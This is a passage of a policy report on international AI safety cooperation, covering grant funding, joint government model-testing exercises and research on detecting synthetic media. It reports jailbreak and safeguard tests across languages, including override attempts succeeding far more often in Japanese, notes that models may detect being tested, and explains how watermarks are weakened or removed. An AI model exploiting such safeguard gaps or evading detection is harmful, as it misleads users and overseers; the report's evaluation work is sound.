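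The public bodies taking part are Britain's AISI, UKRI and research agency ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The other partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with charities and investors. The AI Security Institute's announcement of the grants, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, gives the amount of only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million. Governments therefore supplied at most £21.4 million, and probably a good deal less.

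More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 of those won grants, roughly one in 13 of all applications. After shortlisting, a member of AISI's staff helped each team improve its plan and budget. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), these staff could not sit on the panel that judged the final proposals, because they might have favoured teams they had worked with.

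The three projects AISI chose to describe are all based in North America, so the fund does send money across borders. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that separates fact from opinion and has one component check the hypotheses of another. Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and under the rules reviewers are expected to consider conflicts of interest from the start.

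The partners share an application process more than they share money. DSIT's agreement applies only to projects that DSIT funds, and other partners may use contracts with different terms. Some partners may also score proposals by their own criteria. Companies that apply may receive venture capital in return for equity, whereas universities and charities get ordinary grants. A government that joins therefore gives up less control than the term "pooled fund" implies. This may have made it easier to bring public bodies and AI companies together.

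Grantees own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it, which it can pass on to others. One partner could therefore benefit from work that another paid for. Publication is less certain. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that investors might have concerns about commercial information. A result that stays private loses much of its value as a public good, even if everyone in the coalition can use it.

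The usual rule of payment in arrears also favours applicants with cash reserves. A large university can pay a month's salaries and reclaim the money later, but a small institute in a poorer country may not be able to. AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists the fund as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. AISI has given no reason for the change. Universities can't plan research groups around a fund that has so far made only one round of grants.

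### Joining Horizon Europe

A country that wants steadier funding can join an existing programme with a multi-year budget. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, runs from 2021 to 2027. Countries outside the EU can become associated with it, which means they pay into its budget and their researchers can compete for its grants on largely the same terms as researchers in member states. Some countries are associated with only part of the programme. The United Kingdom has been associated since January 2024.

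Association avoids double review, because the EU runs a single competition and pays the winners wherever they are based. But an associated country has no vote on the programme's priorities, and it may not get its money back, since that depends on how well its researchers do in the competition.

In a recent round, researchers at Southampton won nearly €7.5 million from the European Research Council for four projects. The council is the part of Horizon Europe that funds ideas proposed by researchers themselves. The University of Southampton's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026) describes one project on political trust and another on the ocean under Antarctic sea ice. A researcher with a good proposal on AI safety could compete for money in the same way, although these four grants are not for AI safety.

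Horizon Europe also issues calls on set themes. Granted AI's *Collaborating Across Borders*, a commercial guide to research grants, puts the programme's plans for 2026 and 2027 at €14 billion, including a €90 million call on AI in science. Applicants have to develop trustworthy AI for advanced materials, agriculture and healthcare, but most of the work will presumably use AI to do science, so counting the whole €90 million as safety spending would be misleading. US researchers can join most Horizon Europe projects, but they usually have to bring their own money because the United States is not an associated country.

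### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The United States and the United Kingdom tried to arrange joint research at a higher political level by signing the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, lists US and British science agencies that would set up joint "flagship" programmes using AI in medicine, biotechnology and fusion. The agencies would do this partly through joint calls for proposals and partly by giving researchers time on each country's public AI computers.

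Safety research is a smaller part of the deal. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this part as refocusing the partnership between the two national institutes, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes would develop better ways of measuring AI models, study the most advanced ones and exchange staff.

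None of this came with public money. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither government to any spending. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, and in December 2025 the US government suspended the deal over trade concerns. British officials said the US had pressed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

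Talks restarted in early 2026. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) found only a partial revival by late October, and disagreements over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules remained unresolved. The deal's headline £31 billion was investment promised by technology companies, mostly for AI infrastructure, and some of those promises have since fallen through.

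Tying research to trade thus exposed it to disputes that did not involve researchers. The older arrangement between NSF and UKRI was safer from such disputes because the memorandum left existing agreements untouched. Britain's latest such statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has neither a trade condition nor a budget. Under it, AISI and its Norwegian counterpart would cooperate on testing and security, subject to "available resources".

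### A "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious proposals would have countries build research infrastructure together. One such idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Some supporters want one large public laboratory that trains advanced models. Others would connect existing research centres or build a computing cluster reserved for safety experiments.

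The case for a shared computing cluster for safety research is fairly strong. University researchers can rarely afford to run experiments on very large models, and they often depend on companies for access. Several governments could share the chips, electricity and engineers, and let researchers from any member country apply for time. A laboratory that trained its own advanced models would be harder to justify on safety grounds. It would add a competitor at the frontier, and its members would have to agree on who may see or use the models.

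CERN is an encouraging example of cost sharing because its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, which gives the laboratory a predictable budget. However, its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, took a long time to build. Members approved it in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. By comparison, the Alignment Project made its first grants seven months after its launch.

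Physicists can accept such delays because a tunnel remains useful for decades. CERN's collider runs in one dug in the 1980s for an earlier machine. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a shared cluster would need new funding repeatedly, and a long dispute over its location could leave it out of date by the time it opened.

Members of ITER, the fusion reactor project now nine years behind schedule, contribute mostly by having their own industries build components, which keeps much of the money at home. Parts from many countries then have to fit together, and a fault in one can delay the whole project. A computing cluster would be much simpler to build, but governments might still press for contracts for their own chipmakers and construction firms.

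In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. A pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) followed, which connects computing power, data and researchers in existing institutions. Both RAISE and the €90 million call are mainly about using AI in science, and neither pays for a shared AI safety laboratory.

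Partners can also link computers they already have. In September 2026, a British public body and a US laboratory announced that they would connect two computing systems for fusion research (UK Atomic Energy Authority, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026). AI safety researchers could do the same at modest cost, though controls on computing power and on access to models would limit what they could run.

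### Joint and national sums

The confirmed sums for joint research look small beside the additional £120 million that the British government alone promised AISI in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

| Sum | What it counts | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| £27 million | Support from all partners in the Alignment Project, for 60 projects | At least £5.6 million of it is private |
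| US$1.8 million and A$2.3 million | Public grants to three teams under the NSF–CSIRO call | The projects apply responsible AI to other problems |
| £120 million | Additional British money for AISI's testing and research | It comes on top of an existing budget and may cover several years |

The new money for AISI is more than four times the total funding of the Alignment Project, to which at least 16 organisations belong. Companies also support national projects. OpenAI and Anthropic, both partners in the Alignment Project, will give a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits will probably cost the companies much less than that to provide, and the laboratory can't spend them on salaries.

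The comparison somewhat understates what governments spend on cooperation, because national budgets also pay for joint work that is not recorded as joint funding. For instance, AISI coordinates the Network in 2026, and the British government pays the staff who do this.

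## How government institutes test models together

The Network, which British staff are coordinating in 2026, has published the results of three joint tests of AI models, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The lessons about method remain more useful, especially that two competent teams can easily get different results from the same model.

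### The Network and its new name

Government bodies from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The membership has not changed since.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives only general reasons for the change, citing long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US institute, CAISI, has more specific aims. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus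 Areas* (2026), it takes part to advance technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

Some will read the new name as a retreat from safety. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the missing word in its headline, and later events give this reading some support. NIST's announcement mentions security but not safety. The Network's July 2026 guidance leaves out tests of a model's safeguards, although members tested safeguards together in February 2025.

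Alternatively, the members may have chosen a name that describes what they can agree on. UK AISI reported after the San Diego meeting that they agreed evaluators should set their objectives in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. Institutes concerned with different risks, such as biological weapons and telephone fraud, can all accept a rule about reporting uncertainty. The members left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm.

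The second reading fits the record better, because the joint tests were about method from the start. The first test used school mathematics problems, when the Network still had "safety" in its name. But both readings could be true, since members may have settled on measurement partly because they disagreed about safety. It would help to know whether they will keep testing harmful behaviour together. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third, although Singapore and South Korea followed that one with their own test, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

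### From a list of risks to a score

For example, in the multilingual exercise of February 2025, which Singapore led with Japan, the members tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, they first chose five kinds of risk: privacy violations, breaches of intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. They took 699 prompts from three existing collections and defined an acceptable answer for each kind of risk. An answer about tax evasion, for instance, was acceptable if it did not endorse or enable the crime.

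The members then translated the prompts from English into nine other languages, using both human translators and software, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Even a careful translation can change what a prompt tests. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. Laws also differ between countries. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for breaches of copyright, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

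The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and chose a model from a different family as an automated judge to avoid bias towards related models. Singapore's team tried several settings in advance, including the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The team then ran the test in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing program. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to check whether the computing environment affected the results.

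The judge model decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and then a person fluent in the language decided the same two things. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted, and the human grader wrote down the reason. The members then compared the results across languages. Where an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different grades, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, two graders had judged similar answers differently.

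Testing agents takes more work. For the July 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues report, members also had to translate the tools, which are small programs that an agent can call to read a file or send a payment. In the exercise, the tools only simulated these actions. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Graders also had to read the whole sequence of actions, because an agent may carry out part of a harmful task and then say that it refuses.

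### The three exercises

The table compares the exercises. The last row shows disagreement between institutes for the first exercise, and between automated judges and people for the other two.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in many languages | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity |
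| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; 40 cybersecurity tasks and 13,000 cybersecurity prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Main scores | 94.8% to 96.4% in mathematics, after corrections | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of agent tasks passed |
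| Disagreement | Up to 9.4 points, in reading comprehension | Up to 18.9% of answers, in Japanese | 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on judge and language |

Participation varied a good deal. The next table follows the roles that Adan and colleagues identified in the published reports.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led, ran tests | Led the language strand, ran tests | Led the strand on leaks and fraud, ran tests |
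| United Kingdom | Co-led, ran tests | Led the cybersecurity strand, ran tests | Led the cybersecurity strand, ran tests |
| United States | Co-led, ran tests | Gave input on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No named role | Co-led the language strand, translated, ran its own tests | Translated and graded |
| Australia | No named role | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Translated, graded, ran cybersecurity tests |
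| France | No named role | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark, graded | Supplied tasks, ran its own variant |
| South Korea | No named role | Translated and graded | Translated, graded, ran its own variants |
| European Union | No named role | Gave input on the cybersecurity analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | No named role | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | No named role | Graded Kiswahili | Wrote fraud tasks, translated and graded |

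In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's team first got a score of 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. The three teams exchanged code and records and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on answer length and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

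The reading test produced a larger gap, this time without a mistake by any of the teams. The American score was 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The British score is a better guide to how the model does with basic instructions, which may matter more to a ministry that wants to buy a chatbot. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with good instructions, which will matter more to a ministry that worries about misuse by experts.

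The second exercise found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. There were exceptions, such as privacy, where the models did worse in English than in the other languages. In the cybersecurity strand, the British team ran 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and a French set of 13,000 prompts, ten times each. The main lesson was again practical. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on prompts and software beforehand saved time that the teams would otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in November.

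The third exercise gave the lowest scores. The better of the two agents passed 57% of tasks in its best language, whereas some chat models in the earlier exercise had scored about 99% in their best categories. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* suggests from this that safety may be harder to achieve in agents, but warns that the models and tasks were different. A pass rate of 23% also doesn't mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 77% of cases, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution.

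In the cybersecurity strand, British, Australian and EU teams examined how much test settings matter by running two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, normally ten times each. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), brought almost no extra successes. Going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce uncertainty. But faults in the test environment mattered, and signs of them appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong name for a file.

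Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 also reduced one of the two models' average score on one set of puzzles by about 39%. UK AISI's summary attributes the decline to Model F, but the detailed results of Seah and colleagues show it in Model E, apparently because someone mixed up the two labels.

### How a refusal rate can change

A refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer, depends on the grader, the language and the settings as well as the model. Japan's institute published the clearest figures on the grader's effect, from the second exercise, in which an automated judge and human graders both assessed 400 Japanese answers from each model.

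| | Refusals according to the judge | Refusals according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 67 of 400 (17%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |
| Model 2 | 150 of 400 (38%) | 224 of 400 (56%) |

If one country tested Model 1 with human graders and another tested Model 2 with the automated judge, both would report a refusal rate of 38%, and the models would look equally cautious. But Model 2's refusal rate is 21 percentage points higher than Model 1's when the judge grades both models, and 18 points higher when people do. A shared grader thus gives a fairly good comparison between the two models even if its absolute figures are wrong.

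The judge's errors vary by language, so its figures cannot be corrected by a fixed amount. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer. In Kiswahili, it counted more refusals than people did. It also had trouble with answers that sounded like refusals. In one French test, the password was "Delta012". The model declined to reveal it but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge scored this as keeping the secret.

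On the more serious question of whether an answer was harmful, the judge flagged only 41 of the 81 Japanese answers from Model 1 that people had found unacceptable, though it raised no false alarms. An institute could therefore use such a judge to find some harmful answers quickly, but could not rely on it to find them all.

Human graders were not fully consistent either. Four Korean graders often disagreed with each other, and individual graders sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Graders in that exercise could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. In the July 2025 exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. Judges and people disagreed more there, perhaps partly because of this change and partly because agents are harder to grade.

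On the same collection of prompts, the two models' average refusal rate was 47% in Japanese and about 34% in Mandarin, according to human graders. Different people graded the two languages, so some of this gap may come from how strictly they applied the definition. Models also do not always answer in the language of the prompt. In Japan's test, 62% of the answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English, so the "Japanese" refusal rate partly measures how models behave in English.

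The difference between languages was larger for attacks. Attempts to override Model 1's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A developer that tested the safeguards only in English would have greatly underestimated the risk to Japanese users.

For the third exercise, Korea's institute varied an agent's temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant effect on how many tasks the agent passed. The institutes have not published a case in which temperature changed a refusal rate, but a simplified calculation shows how it could.

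Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and at temperature 1 it refuses a certain prompt with probability *p*. At temperature *T*, this probability becomes *p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)). If *p* is 0.6, the refusal rate rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. If *p* is 0.4, the rate falls to 31% and then approaches zero. In a test with equal numbers of both prompts, these changes cancel out, and the overall refusal rate is 50% at every temperature. A stable average like Korea's could therefore hide large changes in the answers to individual prompts.

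### The guidance of July 2026

The guidance that NAAIMES published in July 2026 deals with many of these problems. Evaluators should first decide why they are testing and define precisely what they want to measure, and only then choose a test. For example, a company that uses a model to screen job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and these aims need different measures. Evaluators should then check that an existing benchmark measures the right thing and is neither too easy nor too hard. The mathematics problems of November 2024 would fail this check as a way to compare leading models; members acknowledged at the time that they were probably too easy.

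The Japanese example shows why results can be compared only if the same grader and criteria are used throughout. A shared grader can still be wrong, so the guidance also recommends checking an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample of answers.

Elicitation is the search for prompts that suit a model. If evaluators try 50 prompts on a set of questions and report the best score, the winning prompt may merely have suited those questions. Under the guidance, they should divide the questions into three separate groups. They explore with a handful, typically use 70% to 80% to improve the prompt and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, without looking at them until they have finished adjusting.

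Dividing the questions this way makes results more trustworthy but less precise. Of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. If the model answers about half correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points with 50 questions, compared with 7 if all 200 counted. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large benchmark can set aside a larger share for the final score. They have much less room to do so with small benchmarks in languages such as Telugu.

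For logging, evaluators should save every input and output, the automated judge's reasoning, the settings, and the versions of the model and the code. They should also record which company ran the model, since providers may offer the same model in versions of different quality. Without such records, the three teams of November 2024 could not have discovered why their mathematics scores differed. NAAIMES also advises starting with small trial runs and reading transcripts, especially of failures, because a model may have found the answers online or detected that it was being tested.

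The guidance excludes tests of safeguards (even automated tests of refusals), tests of agents, studies of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most of what the members tested together in 2025 therefore falls outside their own guidance. According to UK AISI, the members plan further documents with particular attention to agents.

### What to publish and what to test first

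Alongside the guidance, several members published essays on open questions. The Canadian institute's essay explains its proposal for openness with "selective disclosure". Under this proposal, evaluators should be open about their aims and methods so that others can trust a result and compare it with their own.

The institute gives two reasons for withholding dangerous test questions and ways of defeating safeguards. The first is misuse, since detailed questions about pathogens could help someone plan an attack. The second is contamination, since a model may score well from memory if its training data includes the questions. Contamination also makes harmless tests, such as those of school mathematics, less useful after publication.

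The main objection to keeping test questions secret is that outsiders cannot repeat the test, and the members had agreed after San Diego that evaluations should in principle be repeatable. If an institute reports that a model failed a secret test on nerve agents, the public has to trust the institute. Secrecy seems acceptable for the most dangerous topics, where publication could do irreversible harm, but it would be much harder to justify for fraud or privacy. Institutes may have an incentive to keep too many tests secret, because secrecy also protects them from embarrassment.

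The Network, by contrast, released the prompts on a public website in February 2025 but hid which of the two models had received which score. In July 2025 it did not name the models at all. The members probably withheld this information to keep attention on method, and perhaps to stay on good terms with developers, since neither misuse nor contamination explains the decision. But a hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not have used the results, and the developers could not tell from the report which weaknesses were theirs.

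France's institute considered how to test models when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. It recommends first asking which decision the test will inform, who will make that decision, and what result would change the next step. It advises evaluators to begin with light tests, investigate further only if these show signs of a problem, and state the limitations in their report.

The third exercise supports part of this advice. Since longer budgets and more attempts added so little, an institute could have learned nearly as much from a smaller test of the same two models. But a light test may find nothing because it was done poorly. In November 2024, the American team scored over nine points higher than the British team in reading comprehension, mainly because it put more work into the prompt. An institute that stopped after a quick trial could miss a dangerous ability for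 the same reason. The French approach is safer if evaluators spend some of their limited time on elicitation before they conclude that a model lacks an ability. NAAIMES does not say which steps poorly funded evaluators should put first.

### Limits of joint testing

The joint exercises would do poorly by the French standard, because no decision about a particular model depended on them. The Network warned that the February 2025 results did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. The exercises did not oblige developers to fix the weaknesses or governments to respond. The lack of obligations may have made it easier to get ten members to take part.

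Participation is voluntary too. The United States co-led the first exercise, had a small part in the second and was absent from the third. The published reports give no reason for this. The languages covered depend on who volunteers. The Network had no Indian member when it tested Telugu and Hindi, and in February 2025 a single person graded the Telugu answers. In July 2025, the automated judges' grades differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

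Adan and colleagues link this to how the work was divided. The lead institutes' grading tools worked worst in the languages of participants who had the least control over how the tests were run, although those participants were the best placed to notice the errors. The records cannot show that the division of work caused the errors, since models also have less training data in these languages. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. This would take more money and coordination, but it would give more institutes the experience they need to repeat a test alone.

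The choice of models also limits the results. Open-weight models suit joint work because each institute can run its own copy without asking the developer, but the ones used were not the most capable systems available. Members tested only one closed model as a subject across the three exercises, and it remains unnamed. None of the reports describes a joint test of a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. It is also uncertain how well the teams' methods will work on systems that are better at recognising tests.

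Finally, the Network has no Chinese member. In February 2025, Australian staff graded the Mandarin answers and Canadian staff graded the Cantonese ones. This arrangement provides language skills but no contact with the people who test models in China. As long as CAISI sees the Network as a way to counter authoritarian influence, China seems unlikely to be invited, and any exchange between the United States and China on testing will have to happen elsewhere.

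## Joint research on synthetic media and false information

Besides testing models, the Network's members have tried to coordinate research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that an AI system generates or alters. The subject combines four problems: detecting AI-made content, proving where content came from, measuring how false content spreads, and finding out whether it changes people's beliefs. Solving one may not help with the others. A perfect detector would show that a video of a minister was synthetic, but not how many voters saw or believed it.

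### Why researchers need foreign partners

Partners in detection research mainly contribute languages and test material. Most research on detecting synthetic text has dealt with English and a few other languages with plentiful data, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). The agenda also cites early evidence that detectors are more likely to mistake an English essay for AI output if a second-language learner wrote it, a problem that developers will not notice if they test only on native speakers' essays.

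Proving where a file came from depends on other countries because files cross borders. A photograph from Nairobi may pass through a Korean phone, an American platform and a German newspaper, and any of them can lose the record of its origin.

Spread is the hardest of the four to study from one country. A campaign may start on one platform in one language and continue elsewhere in translation, so a national team sees only part of it. Researchers also need legal access to platform data, and that access varies by country.

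Researchers in a single country can measure how a false video affects belief by showing it to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers afterwards, but they need a large sample. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a study needs about 2,450 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point difference in the shift between two countries takes about four times as many people in total, or nearly 20,000. Both teams also have to use the same videos and questions for their results to be comparable.

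### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to content while producing it. One well-known method for text comes from a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite. A language model writes one token at a time and can usually choose from several acceptable tokens. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. It then makes every green token slightly more likely. Readers notice little, because the split changes at each step and an acceptable green token is usually available.

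Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens. In *n* tokens of unmarked text, the count should be about *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 200 tokens, those values are 100 and about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above the expected value, and unmarked text would produce a count that high less than one time in 50,000.

Editing weakens the signal. If an edit keeps only half of the original pairs of neighbouring tokens, the expected count falls to about 115, and unmarked text reaches that count about one time in 50. Translation removes the signal because it replaces all the tokens, so the agenda lists watermarks that survive translation as a research problem. The method also works poorly on short texts, and on quotations or computer code, where the model has little choice of wording.

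Image generators can embed a watermark by spreading a faint pattern over many pixels. Cropping the image, compressing it or having a second AI model redraw it may destroy the watermark, depending on the watermarking method. Attackers can also copy a watermark onto a real photograph so that people dismiss the photograph as fake. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can often switch the watermarking off.

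A watermark is useful only to people who can check it. A newspaper in Jakarta that receives a suspicious video doesn't know which generator made it, so without a common system it would have to ask each developer in turn. If developers published their keys, anyone could check for a watermark, but the marks would also be easier to remove or forge. Developers could instead agree on a shared service that checks files without revealing the keys, but they would have to decide who may use it.

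### Signed provenance records

A provenance record openly shows where a file came from. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, its software records facts such as the time and the device. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the facts and the hash with a private key. A certificate from a recognised authority identifies the key's holder.

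Anyone who opens the file can recompute the hash, check the signature with the matching public key, and see whether the authority that issued the certificate is on a list of trusted authorities. Editing software can add a signed record of each change, and an image generator can sign a record stating that the picture is synthetic.

The easiest way to defeat such a record is to delete it. The record is metadata that accompanies the picture without being part of it, so a screenshot loses it and many platforms strip it out when users upload a file. A missing record proves very little, because most genuine photographs don't have one either. The standard allows for a "soft binding", a watermark or digital fingerprint that helps software find a lost record in a database, but this brings back the weaknesses of watermarks. Someone who steals a signing key can also attach a false history to any file,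 and a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

Every device, program and platform that handles a file has to read the same format and preserve it. C2PA has rivals, including the open-source specification SEAL. The Network's members described adoption of all these standards in 2025 as growing but at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues think the largest barrier for metadata, watermarks and detectors is now standardising them and integrating them into applications. They accept that people can get around all three, but point out that fingerprinting in forensic science is useful even though people can get around it too.

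Even with a common format, people must still decide whom to trust. If the recognised authorities are mostly American and European companies, a small radio station in Kenya may struggle to get a certificate, and its genuine footage may look suspect beside signed material. Records can also identify the person filming, which is dangerous if they are recording police violence. The human rights organisation WITNESS has begun to study such effects, and the agenda calls for much more research on them outside the richer countries.

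### Trained detectors

When content has neither a watermark nor a record, researchers can only examine the content itself. Developers train a detector on many examples labelled "real" or "synthetic" until it learns statistical differences between them, such as odd textures in an image or unusually predictable wording. The detector then gives each new item a score, and the user sets the threshold above which an item counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items.

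Deepfake detectors do worst on material unlike their training data, and every new generator produces such material. According to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025), a joint team from Australia's CSIRO and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University divided detection into five steps, identified 18 factors that affect accuracy, and found that none of the 16 leading detectors it assessed could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector trained on celebrities' faces was much less effective on people who were not famous. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images under conditions meant to resemble real use and also concluded that detection is still difficult.

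The celebrity result suggests that foreign partners can help because a national team can collect examples of faces, voices and accents that a developer elsewhere lacks. Other teams benefit only if all teams use the same test sets and report errors in the same way, but the Network's members found a "notable lack" of such standardised evaluations.

People are not a reliable substitute for detectors. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested how well viewers could tell real footage from three kinds of AI video. Viewers correctly identified 79% of clips in which AI had animated a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended the frame of a video, and 43% of those made from a text description. They also misjudged 36% of the real footage, often mistaking nature scenes for AI. If people doubt this much genuine video, a politician caught on camera can plausibly claim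 that the recording is fake. An earlier study across several countries (Frank and colleagues, 2024, cited in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 2026) found that AI-made images, audio and text were often nearly indistinguishable from human work.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when synthetic items are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 1% are synthetic, with a detector that catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic items and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of items that are synthetic, *s* is the share of synthetic items that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of real items that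 it wrongly flags.

The same detector is much more useful to a newsroom that checks only suspicious items. If half of them are synthetic, 95% of its alarms are correct. A platform that checks everything mainly needs fewer false alarms. If *f* falls from 5% to 0.5%, about 66% of alarms are correct. The detector can also be less reliable in some languages. If it wrongly flagged 15% of genuine items in Kiswahili, or nearly 1,500 items, only 6% of its alarms in that language would be correct.

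These errors also distort estimates of how much synthetic content is circulating. In the first example, the detector flags 5.9% of items, although only 1% are synthetic. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for this by subtracting *f* from the flagged share and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. But a small mistake in *f* can change the estimate considerably. If the true value in one country is 5.5% and researchers assume 5%, they will estimate that 1.55% of items are synthetic. The country would then appear to have about one and a half times the share of synthetic items in a neighbouring country where the true share is also 1%.

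### The Network's agenda and its funding

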